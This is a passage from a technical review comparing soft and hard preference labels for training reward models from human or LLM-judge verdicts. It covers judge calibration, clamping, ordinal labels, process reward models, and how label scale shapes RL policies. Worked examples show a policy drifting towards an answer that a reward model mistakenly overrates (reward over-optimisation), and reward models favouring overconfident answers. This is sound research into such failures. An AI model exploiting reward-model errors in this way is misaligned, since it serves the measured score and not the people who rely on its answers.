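The cost depends on how long the reasoning is. Lee and colleagues estimated 830 tokens for the prompt and 61 for the reasoning, which came to $0.057 per comparison for both orders at GPT-4's prices in 2023. From these figures one can work out the cost of more chains:

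| Chains per order | Cost if the provider charges for the prompt each time | Cost if it charges for the prompt once per order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| 5 | $0.29 | $0.09 |
| 16 | $0.91 | $0.17 |

At the higher price, sixteen chains would have cost more than the paper's estimate of $0.67 for a human label. Charging for the prompt only once helps much less when the reasoning is long. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning, five chains per order would cost $1.25 at the same prices, compared with $0.29 for one.

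A developer could spend the same money on judging more pairs rather than sampling several chains of reasoning for each one. Five chains for each of 1,000 pairs and one chain for each of 5,000 pairs both produce 5,000 verdicts, but the larger set covers more kinds of answers. One chain per pair is probably better if the aim is only to train a reward model, prompts are plentiful and extra pairs are cheap to produce. Several chains per pair are more useful when the developer needs to know which comparisons are doubtful, for example to send them to human raters.

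### Two tests of averaging with different results

Bai and colleagues averaged the probabilities from five chains of thought for each of their 438 evaluation questions and reported "a further small boost" in accuracy over a single chain.

Lee and colleagues found the opposite on summarisation. One greedy chain per order agreed with people 78.0% of the time. With sixteen sampled chains per order, agreement was lower at every sampling temperature they tried:

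| Sampling temperature | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 1.0 | 72.8% |

A higher sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which Lee and colleagues suggest makes the reasoning worse. In one of their examples, a chain sampled at 1.0 overlooks an invented detail in one summary and treats it as a point in the other's favour. This would explain the pattern in the table, and it means the test doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. A fairer baseline would be one chain sampled at the same temperature. Using four chains instead of sixteen changed accuracy by no more than 0.4 points.

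The test also doesn't assess calibration, because the agreement measure rounds every label to 0 or 1. Less accurate verdicts can still make better soft labels. A judge that assigns 1.0 to every pick and is right 78.0% of the time has a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better). One that assigns 0.728 to every pick and is right 72.8% of the time has a score of 0.20. Averaged labels could be better still if the chains disagree mostly on difficult comparisons, but Lee and colleagues didn't measure this.

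### Clamping and temperature scaling after reasoning

Clamping is the easiest remedy to apply, because it needs neither extra chains nor human verdicts. But it lowers confidence on easy and hard comparisons alike. In the example, clamping to 40–60% sets both target reward gaps to 0.41, which is tolerable for the close comparison, where the gap should be 0.62, but far too small for the easy one, where it should be 3.89.

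Temperature scaling at least uses evidence to set how much the judge's confidence is reduced. If a judge gives nearly all its picks a probability of 0.9999 and 83% of them are right, the fitted temperature is about 5.8 and nearly all the labels become 0.83. The average confidence is then correct, but the labels still don't show which 17% of the picks are wrong.

A temperature this large also magnifies tiny differences between the original probabilities. With a temperature of 5.8, a probability of 0.999 becomes 0.77 and one of 0.99999 becomes 0.88. When the judge reasons before its verdict, that difference may reflect little more than how firmly it worded its conclusion. If verdicts with higher probabilities are no more reliable in a human-checked sample, the developer would do better to give every verdict the same label, set at the judge's measured accuracy.

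### Asking for a stated confidence

A judge may write that both summaries cover the main points and that A is slightly clearer. The probability of the token "A" will still be close to 1, but if the developer asks for a number, the judge can output 60%. A stated confidence can therefore preserve uncertainty in the judge's reasoning with almost no extra computation. It can't show that another chain of reasoning would have favoured B, so a developer might still want to average the stated numbers over several chains.

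Asking the judge to argue both sides, as Hsiao did, should make it less likely to pick a winner early and spend the rest of its reasoning defending that choice.

A simpler option is to ask the judge for a graded verdict. Wang and colleagues let GPT-4o choose from five grades, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better", and converted the grades to evenly spaced numbers from 1 to 0.

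| GPT-4o's squared error | Two options | Five grades |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, without reasoning | 0.101 | 0.087 |
| MT-Bench, with reasoning | 0.136 | 0.129 |
| RewardBench, without reasoning | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| RewardBench, with reasoning | 0.094 | 0.099 |

The grades helped on MT-Bench, where people often disagree, and hurt on RewardBench, where every pair has a definite winner. When the judge reasoned first, the grades made little difference on either benchmark, so a finer scale alone doesn't undo the push towards 0 or 1.

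### Dropping the reasoning

The most direct remedy is to have the judge answer immediately and use its token probabilities. In the Judgment Distribution study, this lowered GPT-4o's squared error on both benchmarks but reduced its accuracy on one of them by 1.4 points. Across 961 MT-Bench pairs with several human votes, the judge's spread also correlated slightly better with the spread of the votes (0.27 without reasoning, 0.19 with it). Both correlations are weak, so even without reasoning, the judge's spread is a poor guide to which comparisons people disagree about.

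Small judges that need reasoning to compare two answers can score each answer separately instead. Wang and colleagues turned the two distributions of scores into a preference between 0 and 1, based on the difference between the average scores and moved towards 0.5 when the scores were uncertain. For Llama-3.1-8B, separate scores without reasoning were better on every measure than a reasoned choice between the answers:

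| Llama-3.1-8B | Names the better answer, with reasoning | Scores each answer, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: accuracy | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| RewardBench: squared error | 0.187 | 0.155 |
| MT-Bench: accuracy | 80.0% | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench: squared error | 0.126 | 0.104 |

Separate scoring has the further advantage that there is no order of answers to correct for.

For mathematics and code, dropping the reasoning usually does more harm than good. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge would lose 19 points of accuracy, and better calibration is unlikely to make up for the extra wrong labels. Safety is different because the judge mostly has to apply a policy rather than work something out. When Jayarao and colleagues gave the same judge a detailed rubric and switched thinking off, it was right on 95.3% of the safety comparisons, compared with 87.7% with thinking and no rubric. A developer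 who wants soft labels for harmlessness could therefore start with a rubric and immediate verdicts, then check the probabilities against a sample of human judgements.

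## Do soft labels produce better reward models than hard ones?

Soft labels have produced better reward models when the hard labels contained many errors and the soft labels' probabilities came from a strong model. Hard labels did better in a large test on mathematical reasoning, where the soft values measured something other than correctness. Most of this evidence comes from human preferences or the scores of other reward models, and very little from language models acting as judges.

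Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy, the share of held-out pairs they rank correctly, but accuracy can miss large changes in the rewards. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the winner and loser at random in some of the human comparisons in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. A reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly when 30% of the labels were swapped. The average gap between its rewards for the winner and the loser had already halved when about 16% were swapped.

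### Estimating the strength of human preferences

The most detailed experiments on comparisons used reward models to soften human labels. They appear in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* and *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The two papers have the same lead authors and share their HH-RLHF experiments, including the figures and example pairs, so they count as one study. The second paper adds a summarisation dataset, two public benchmarks and a simpler way of making soft labels.

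HH-RLHF contains about 170,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful or more harmless answer. The researchers trained ten reward models on these choices, each in a different order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's and averaged the difference over the ten models. They call this average the preference strength, μ.

A negative μ means the models score the answer the crowdworker rejected higher than the chosen one, even though they trained on that pair. This happened for about 25% of the HH-RLHF pairs and about 15% of the summarisation pairs. To check whether such labels were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 judge held-out pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest μ, 54.4% of those with μ near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

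Wang and colleagues turn the strength into a soft label with the logistic function, so the target is σ(μ). They compare this with two other remedies:

- Flipping reverses the labels of the pairs with the lowest μ and leaves the rest as they are.
- An adaptive margin keeps every label at 1 but subtracts μ from the reward gap inside the logistic function, so clear pairs need a larger gap to reach the same loss.

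Both papers print the margin outside the logarithm, where it would not affect training, so they presumably used the usual form described here.

The table applies these remedies to three of the study's example pairs. In the first, the crowdworker preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on studying. In the second, the two answers are nearly identical questions about running. In the third, the chosen answer refuses to reveal a singer's home address and the rejected one complies. The last four columns give the push on the reward gap at the start of training, when the gap is 0.

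| Pair | μ | Soft label | Hard label | Flipping | Soft label's push | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | −5.86 | 0.003 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.003 |
| Ambiguous | 0.003 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Clear | 9.16 | 0.9999 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +1.00 |

The soft label therefore flips the mislabelled pair, gives no weight to the ambiguous one and treats the clear one almost like a hard label. The margin gives the mislabelled pair almost no weight at first, but once the model has learned from other pairs that the gap should be −5.86, the margin pushes the gap back up with a strength of 0.50. This would explain why the researchers saw accuracy decline late in training with the margin, though less than with hard labels alone.

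### Mislabelled, ambiguous and clear pairs

A reward model trained only on the 20% of pairs with the lowest μ did worse than chance on the validation set. When the researchers flipped these labels, a model trained on them did about as well as one trained on ordinary pairs. Once the labels of the lowest 10% were flipped, making them soft worked better than adding a margin alone or a fixed amount of smoothing.

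Models trained only on ambiguous pairs (ranked between 20% and 40%) were correct about half the time. Adding a margin helped slightly and smoothing made almost no difference, as one would expect when there is so little to learn.

On the clearest 10% of pairs, training with hard labels made the training loss fall quickly while the validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting. Fixed smoothing slowed this, but accuracy fell later. Soft labels based on μ worked best, probably because they limit the gap for each pair and the limit varies between pairs.

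On the full dataset, accuracy with hard labels peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then dropped. At 32 comparisons per step, that is close to one full pass over the training data. Soft labels and flipping kept accuracy stable for longer. A developer who stops after one pass, as many do, would avoid much of the damage from hard labels.

The result also depended on the test data. On the original validation labels, the model trained on hard labels reached a higher peak than those trained with soft or flipped labels. This advantage disappeared on two validation sets that the researchers had cleaned with GPT-4. The model had partly learned to predict the crowdworkers' mistakes, and those predictions counted as correct under the original labels.

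### Was it the softness that helped?

The study reports reward model accuracy mostly as curves, but it gives numbers for the policies trained with each reward model. GPT-4-turbo compared each policy's answers with those of a policy whose reward model was trained on the original hard labels. Each cell shows wins and losses on 100 prompts, and the rest were ties.

| Reward model trained with | Harmless dialogue | Helpful dialogue | Summaries of Reddit posts | Summaries of news |
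|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
| Flipped labels and margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52–34 |
| Soft labels | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

In harmless dialogue, flipping did about as well as soft labels even though flipped labels are still hard, so most of the benefit there must have come from finding the wrong labels. On Reddit posts, where fewer labels were wrong, the margin did about as well as soft labels, so information about preference strength helped even when the target stayed at 1. Soft labels are the only method in the table that was never far behind the best, which is a good reason to use them. However, with 100 prompts per cell, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

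The hard-label baseline was also at a disadvantage, because the other methods could draw on ten extra reward models. An AI judge gives probabilities without them, but its probabilities may be worse. The ten models had learned from the rest of the data, so their combined predictions could correct a crowdworker's mistake. If a judge gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.97, using that probability as a soft label doesn't correct the error.

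*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) scales the loss by the strength of human preferences, so that strong preferences count for more. The label stays at 1, so near ties have less effect on training but still put no limit on the gap between the two responses' rewards. The paper cites earlier work in which this loss did better than the ordinary loss and a loss with a margin, but it does not name soft labels among the alternatives.

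### Ordinal feedback

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies labels with several levels, such as "better", "slightly better" and "same". It argues against the common practice of discarding ties and merging slight preferences with strong ones. Meta's Llama 3 team, for example, collected four levels of preference, then treated the top two as equal and dropped the rest.

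Their theory rests on one assumption. Let $z^{*}$ be the share of the population that prefers answer 1, and $Z$ the label that a pair receives. The labels must be right on average:

$$E[Z \mid \text{prompt, answer 1, answer 2}] = z^{*}$$

If 80% of people prefer answer 1, the labels are assumed to average 0.8. A system with only the labels 0 and 1 can meet this assumption by giving a 1 in 80% of cases. A system that also allows 0.5 can give a 1 in 60% of cases and a 0.5 in the other 40%, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. To help human annotators meet the assumption, Liu and colleagues suggest defining "slightly better" as an answer that 75% of people would prefer.

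The main theorem is that finer labels never increase Rademacher complexity, provided that each finer label is the average of the coarser labels it replaces. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. By this measure, labels that give the true probability are at least as good as labels with five levels or three, and all of these are at least as good as labels of 0 and 1. This formalizes the argument that soft labels remove the noise that comes from drawing labels at random. The theorem compares upper bounds, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular reward model will improve.

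The theorem does not apply to ordinary hard labels. Rounding gives a pair with $z^{*}=0.8$ the label 1 every time, so the average label is 1 instead of 0.8. The theorem also does not apply if the judge is overconfident, whether its labels are soft or hard.

### What the ordinal experiments compared

Liu and colleagues used a reward model with 27 billion parameters to assign a probability to each of the 80,000 preference pairs in a public collection. They then trained much smaller reward models on this probability or on a coarser label drawn from it at random. The experiments used no new human labels and no language model as judge. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, on held-out pairs from the same collection and on RewardBench.

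| Labels | Llama 1B, same collection | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same collection | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

Soft and hard labels produced nearly the same accuracy on data similar to the training data, but on RewardBench, training on full probabilities scored about five points higher than training on hard labels. Most of that gain came from adding a third label level for ties, which raised Llama's accuracy by 3.5 points and Gemma's by 3.4.

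These gains probably overstate the advantage of soft labels over ordinary hard ones, because the 0 and 1 labels came from a random draw that sometimes marked the less likely answer as the winner. The trained models' loss against the large model's probabilities was about 0.57, close to the lowest possible loss if every label were 0.74. If the labels were that soft, the draw reversed about a quarter of them. Rounding would have reversed none, but it would have erased the differences in how strongly the large model preferred one answer.

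The choice of teacher also favoured soft labels. The 27-billion-parameter model led the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, so copying its probabilities closely was a good way to do well on that benchmark. The result is convincing evidence that a small reward model learns more from a strong model's probabilities than from random draws, but a typical judge's probabilities are less reliable.

A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of pairs at 32,768. The loss below is again measured against the large model's probabilities. A model that scored every answer the same would have a loss of 0.69.

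| Share of ties | Gemma's loss | Gemma's accuracy, same collection | Gemma's accuracy, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.48 | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 0.60 | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 0.58 | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 0.61 | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 48.1% | 49.3% |

When trained without ties, Gemma ranked the answers well, but its loss was nine times that of a model that scores every answer the same, so its reward gaps must have been extreme. Making a quarter of the labels ties fixed this without reducing accuracy. Gemma learned nothing from ties alone, as expected. Developers who use hard labels could therefore limit the gaps by recording the judge's near ties as 0.5 instead of rounding them to 0 or 1.

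### How much evidence comes from AI judges?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained reward models on both soft and hard versions of the same language model's judgements. Recent work often picks one format without testing the other. Fang and colleagues, for example, train on the share of human annotators who prefer each answer, which is a soft label.

An older study, *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), shows how weak an AI judge's preferences can be. It reproduced Anthropic's method with LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, as the judge. The paper argues that labels made this way are noisy because both answers come from the same prompt and are often very similar in quality.

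In one example, both answers help a user to harm someone's reputation, and the judge gives the second a probability of 0.577. This pair was at the 60th percentile of label strength, so most of the judge's labels were closer to 0.5. A label of 0.577 trains the reward model towards a reward gap of only 0.31. The soft label is closer to the truth here, since neither answer is clearly better, while a hard label records a full win for the second. Small gaps are also easy to enlarge by multiplying all the rewards by a constant. But if a weak judge gives even its good verdicts probabilities close to 0.5, soft labels may leave the reward model with little to learn from.

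The closest recent test, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, used judges' labels to rate 55 language models rather than to train a reward model. Each judge compared about 25,000 pairs of answers. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, with one strength per language model, to either hard labels with ties or probabilities calibrated on human votes. They then compared the resulting Elo ratings with ratings from people.

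With hard labels, the eight judges ranked the models in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. But their ratings were wrong by 28 to 63 Elo points on average, because strong models scored too high and weak ones too low. Calibrated soft labels reduced the average error to 17.9 points. A difference of 63 Elo points is equivalent to a reward gap of 0.36, and 17.9 points to a gap of 0.10.

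Soft labels did better because they record the size of a win, as expected from the loss function. The judges' scores differed by a median of 0.61 points between two of the strongest models and by 1.54 between one of the strongest and one of the weakest, but hard labels counted both as full wins. The improvement may not be the same size for a reward model, which has to predict strengths from text and can't store one number per competitor. The soft labels also benefited from human votes that the hard labels didn't use.

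### Why hard labels won for reasoning steps

The strongest result against soft labels comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. To label each step by Monte Carlo estimation, they had a language model finish the solution eight times from that point and counted how many attempts reached the correct final answer.

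The soft label was the share of attempts that succeeded. The hard label was 1 if at least one attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. A step with one success in eight attempts therefore had a soft label of 0.125 and a hard label of 1, whereas rounding the soft label would give 0.

In the first comparison, soft and hard labels did about equally well on two tests. One test used the reward model's scores to pick the best of eight solutions. The other, ProcessBench, measures how well the model finds the first wrong step in a solution, using an F1 score that balances finding errors against accepting correct solutions.

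| Training labels | Accuracy of the chosen solution | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, from eight attempts | 64.4% | 40.2 |
| Hard, from eight attempts | 65.5% | 40.2 |
| Human labels | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The team then labelled 3 million examples and kept only the 1.5 million where a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, agreed with the eight attempts on where the first error was. Filtering improved results with both kinds of label, but hard labels then did substantially better than soft ones on both tests. Zhang and colleagues believe that noise had hidden this difference before filtering.

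The paper gives two reasons for the result. First, a step in a proof is either correct or not, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step makes it harder to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. Second, eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 18 percentage points.

Working through four kinds of step shows why filtering would favour hard labels:

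| Step | Success rate per attempt | Average soft label | Chance of a hard label of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy problem | 90% | 0.90 | almost 100% |
| Correct, difficult problem | 20% | 0.20 | 83% |
| Wrong, but the model often recovers | 30% | 0.30 | 94% |
| Wrong, and the model never recovers | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Before filtering, both formats give misleading labels in the third row. The judge should notice that error, and since the eight attempts usually miss it, the filter removes the example. The remaining hard labels are mostly right. The soft label in the second row is still about 0.20, because the filter doesn't account for how hard the problem is. More attempts would only estimate the 20% more precisely.

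Performance fell when the team required more of the eight attempts to succeed before labelling a step correct. The best-performing hard label was therefore not the soft label rounded at 0.5, which would have done worse. The loss function may also have affected the comparison, because the team described using squared error for soft labels and cross-entropy for hard ones. Soft labels don't require squared error, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives a single cross-entropy loss for both.

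*MM-PRM* (2025) chose soft labels for problems with images, arguing that a hard threshold would misrepresent a sound step that has a low success rate because the problem is difficult. That is a fair objection to a high threshold, but the soft label for such a step is also low. *GenPRM* (2025) accepts that hard labels are better, but notes that many steps that sometimes lead to a correct answer are still wrong. It divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it. A fall from 25% to 20% gives 0.8 and a fall from 90% to 20% gives 0.22, so a step no longer scores low just because the problem is difficult.

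### Does the result apply to comparisons of answers?

The Qwen result shows that a soft label can measure the wrong thing. The share of successful attempts predicts whether a model will eventually solve the problem, but the reward model was supposed to learn whether the step is correct. A judge's probability that answer 1 is better is at least an estimate of what the reward model should learn, even when it is badly calibrated.

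The correct target can also depend on the kind of question. A reasoning step is either right or wrong, but on matters of taste the target is the share of people who prefer a response, and a hard label exaggerates the majority. Soft labels are still useful on matters of fact if verdicts given with a probability of 0.7 are wrong more often than those given with 0.95, though a hard label from checking the answer is better than any estimate.

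A reward model trained on a judge's direct step-by-step verdicts was also better at finding errors than one trained on Monte Carlo labels from the eight attempts. Both used the same 860,000 solutions, and the first scored 46.5 on ProcessBench, against 40.1 for the second. The verdicts were hard labels, and the team didn't try using the judge's probabilities as soft ones.

### When each label won

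When labels are noisy, soft labels have an advantage over hard ones only if their probabilities show which labels are doubtful. The ten reward models in the preference-strength study could identify doubtful labels, and their soft labels worked better than the original choices. In the first Qwen comparison, soft labels brought no improvement because the soft and hard labels came from the same eight attempts and shared their errors.

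Filtering reduces the advantage of soft labels because it removes many of the wrong labels whose influence they would have weakened. Hard labels are then difficult to improve on if the remaining examples have a definite right answer. For matters of taste, however, filtering out the doubtful pairs leaves the clearest ones, where hard labels caused the most overfitting. Nobody seems to have repeated the Qwen experiment on ordinary comparisons, so the effect of filtering them is unknown.

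Whether soft labels help probably depends most on the quality of the probabilities. Soft labels did best when they came from a large reward model or from judges calibrated on human votes, and worst when they measured future success instead of correctness. An overconfident judge's probabilities are already close to hard labels, so using them as soft labels would change little unless the developer corrects them first.

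## How does the choice of label change a model's behaviour after reinforcement learning?

The choice of label affects a policy's behaviour by changing the gaps between the rewards that the reward model gives to different answers. A larger gap shifts the policy more strongly towards the higher-scoring answer. If a label format shrinks every gap by the same factor, a developer can undo the effect by lowering the KL penalty. Changes in the relative sizes of the gaps are harder to undo, and they affect which of the reward model's mistakes the policy exploits.

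### From reward gap to behaviour

For a single prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting policy's probability of giving answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the trained policy's probability. With β as the strength of the KL penalty (τ in the earlier formula), the objective for this prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$, which is $r(y)-\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))-\beta$, must therefore be the same for every answer. Setting it equal for answers 1 and 2 and rearranging gives

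$$\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi(2)}=\frac{\pi_0(1)}{\pi_0(2)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. The best gap for a label is the logarithm of the label's odds, so at β = 1 the policy multiplies the starting odds by the label's odds.

| Label | Target gap | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.5 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
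|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 4 | 16 | about 1 million |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 | 9,801 | about 9 × 10¹⁹ |

Suppose the starting policy adds a comforting phrase to 5% of its replies, and the reward model scores replies with the phrase higher by a fixed gap. At β = 1, a gap learned from labels of 0.6 raises the share of replies with the phrase to 7%, compared with 17% for labels of 0.8 and 84% for labels of 0.99. This effect of extreme labels could have contributed to the extreme responses that Bai and colleagues saw without clamping. A hard label sets no finite gap, so its effect on the policy depends on when the reward model's training stopped.

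Many developers use much weaker penalties than these. Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.001, as do Agnihotri and Kapoor. At that value, even a gap of 0.41 gives a factor of about 10¹⁷⁶, so the best policy would practically never give the losing answer, whether the label was 0.6 or 0.99. Training normally ends long before the policy reaches that point, so its behaviour also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and the size of the gap mainly affects how fast the policy changes.

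### Does clamping only shrink the reward?

The simplest explanation for clamping's reported benefit is that smaller rewards move the policy less. If clamping divided every reward gap by five, the developer could have achieved the same effect by keeping the original labels and making β five times as large.

A uniform reduction may also have no effect, because many training setups rescale the rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. In its original form, it then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 2, 0, 0 and −2 become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do rewards one-fifth as large (0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4).

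Dividing by each group's own standard deviation also removes information that soft labels are meant to provide. Suppose the rewards of two answers differ by 2 for one prompt and by 0.2 for another. After the division, both pairs differ by the same amount, so the policy learns as much from the near tie as from the clear win. Dividing all rewards by one constant would preserve the difference between the prompts. Agnihotri and Kapoor left out the division, so their rewards kept their original scale.

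### Effects that rescaling cannot undo

Clamping does not shrink all gaps equally. Suppose a judge gives an accurate answer a 0.99 probability of beating an inaccurate one when the two are otherwise alike. It gives a friendlier answer 0.65, and a longer answer 0.65. If the reward model learns these three gaps and adds them up, it scores a short, blunt, accurate answer against a long, friendly, inaccurate one as follows:

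| Labels | Value of accuracy | Value of friendliness | Value of length | Lead of the accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 4.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 3.36 |
| Clamped to 40–60% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.41 |

With clamped labels, the policy learns to prefer the inaccurate answer, and changing the KL penalty or the reward scale can't reverse this. Hard labels cause a similar problem if the judge's verdicts never vary, because then none of the three gaps has a limit.

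Clamping compares better when the judge reasons first and its probabilities are nearly all 0 or 1. The reward gap for a quality then depends on how often the judge favours it. Suppose the judge always favours a cautious tone and favours brevity in 60% of cases. With unclamped labels, caution might have a reward gap of 4.60 by the time training stops and brevity 0.41, a ratio of about 11 to 1. Clamping to 40–60% reduces these to 0.41 and 0.08, a ratio of 5 to 1.

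In this case clamping halves the relative weight of the quality that the judge always favours, and rescaling the rewards does not undo this. This could explain why clamping made responses less extreme, but it is only a hypothesis.

Clamping only the AI labels gives human comparisons more influence, and rescaling the reward model's scores can't undo that. If the developer adds another reward, such as a fixed penalty for long answers, shrinking the reward model's scores makes the penalty count for more, unless the developer rescales each reward separately.

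Finally, reinforcement learning moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training pairs, which usually resemble what the starting policy writes. Since rewards for separate features can add up, five comforting phrases worth about 0.41 each may raise a reply's score by 2.03, even though the judge would have rated the reply as absurd.

Clamping limits the reward for accidental features, such as an unusual phrase that appears in only one winning answer. This matters because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest.

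### How over-optimisation happens

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, the true reward rises while the policy is close to its starting point, but falls if training continues.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Answer A is good and has a true reward of 1, while B and C are bad and have true rewards of 0. The reward model correctly gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, but mistakenly gives C a score of 2. The starting policy chooses A 30% of the time, B 69% and C 1%. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

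| KL penalty β | Share of A | Share of C | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 52% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 16% | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 83% | 1.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

At first A gains most, because it scores well and was already common. With a weaker penalty, C's higher score outweighs its rarity. The reward model's average score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that number won't notice the decline.

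If all three scores were divided by five, the policy would still reach the state in the fourth row, but at β = 0.04 instead of 0.2. Shrinking only the mistaken score helps more. If C scored 1.41, 0.41 above A, the policy would still choose A 79% of the time at β = 0.2. But C would take over at a low enough β, because the reward model still ranks it first. Moderate labels can therefore delay over-optimisation, but they can't prevent it if the ranking is wrong.

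### Labels that soften during training

To keep rare, mistaken comparisons from producing such scores, Zhu and colleagues soften the labels after each pass over the data. Their method, iterative data smoothing, uses the rule

$$p_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta)\,p_{\text{old}}+\eta\,\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

where η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the label moves towards the reward model's current prediction. They used η = 0.7 in their experiments with language models.

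Suppose two comparisons both start with a label of 1. Many others in the data resemble the first, so the reward model soon predicts its outcome with confidence. The second is unlike anything else. With invented predictions, the labels develop like this:

| Comparison | Prediction after pass 1 | New label | Prediction after pass 2 | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common type | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
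| Rare type | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

After two passes, the target gap is about 2.8 for the common type of comparison and 0.3 for the rare one. Frequent comparisons quickly move the prediction from 0.5 towards the observed outcomes, so their labels change little. A rare comparison barely changes the prediction, which stays near 0.5, so its label moves towards 0.5.

A judge's soft label reflects how clear the comparison looked to the judge, while smoothing also depends on how well the rest of the data support the verdict. If a judge is confidently wrong about an unusual pair, its soft label will be close to 1, but smoothing can still reduce it. A developer could in principle start with soft labels and then smooth them.

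For the theory to hold, labels must change more slowly than rewards for common pairs and faster than rewards for rare ones. Zhu and colleagues also prove, in an analysis where all comparisons of a pair share one label, that all rewards would become equal if training continued until nothing changed. The method therefore depends on stopping training early enough. In their experiments, they returned to the best checkpoint, or saved version of the model, at the end of each pass.

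The same theory explains why ordinary hard labels often work well when training is short. If all rewards start equal, the first gradient step changes each answer's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the earlier example, A is compared with B 1,000 times and loses its only comparison with C. A would have about 461 more wins than losses, and C would have one more. A's reward is then far above C's despite the unlucky comparison, and C can overtake it only with further training.

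For the main experiment, the researchers relabelled the HH-RLHF pairs with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores served as the true reward. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. With ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while with smoothing the loss on new data kept falling.

They then trained a policy with 125 million parameters against the best checkpoint from each method. The true reward started to decline within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the smoothed one. Because the ordinary reward model was also taken at its best point, smoothing did more than protect against too many training passes.

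On a second dataset, of summaries, the reward models had similar loss and accuracy, but the policies trained with them still earned clearly different true rewards. Small differences between reward models on held-out pairs can therefore lead to large differences between policies trained to maximise their scores.

The results are encouraging for methods that make poorly supported labels less extreme, but the policy was tiny by current standards, and the "true" reward came from another reward model rather than from people. The paper also compares label smoothing to hard labels, not to soft or clamped labels from an AI judge.

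### Overconfident labels and overconfident answers

A policy can also be overconfident, for example by claiming to be 90% sure of a wrong answer. This is a different problem from a judge assigning 0.97 to a verdict that should get 0.83. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traced overconfident answers to a bias in reward models.

In one test, reward models scored two copies of the same RewardBench answer, each with an added line stating a confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. One copy stated a confidence between 7 and 10, and the other between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, whether the answer was good or bad.

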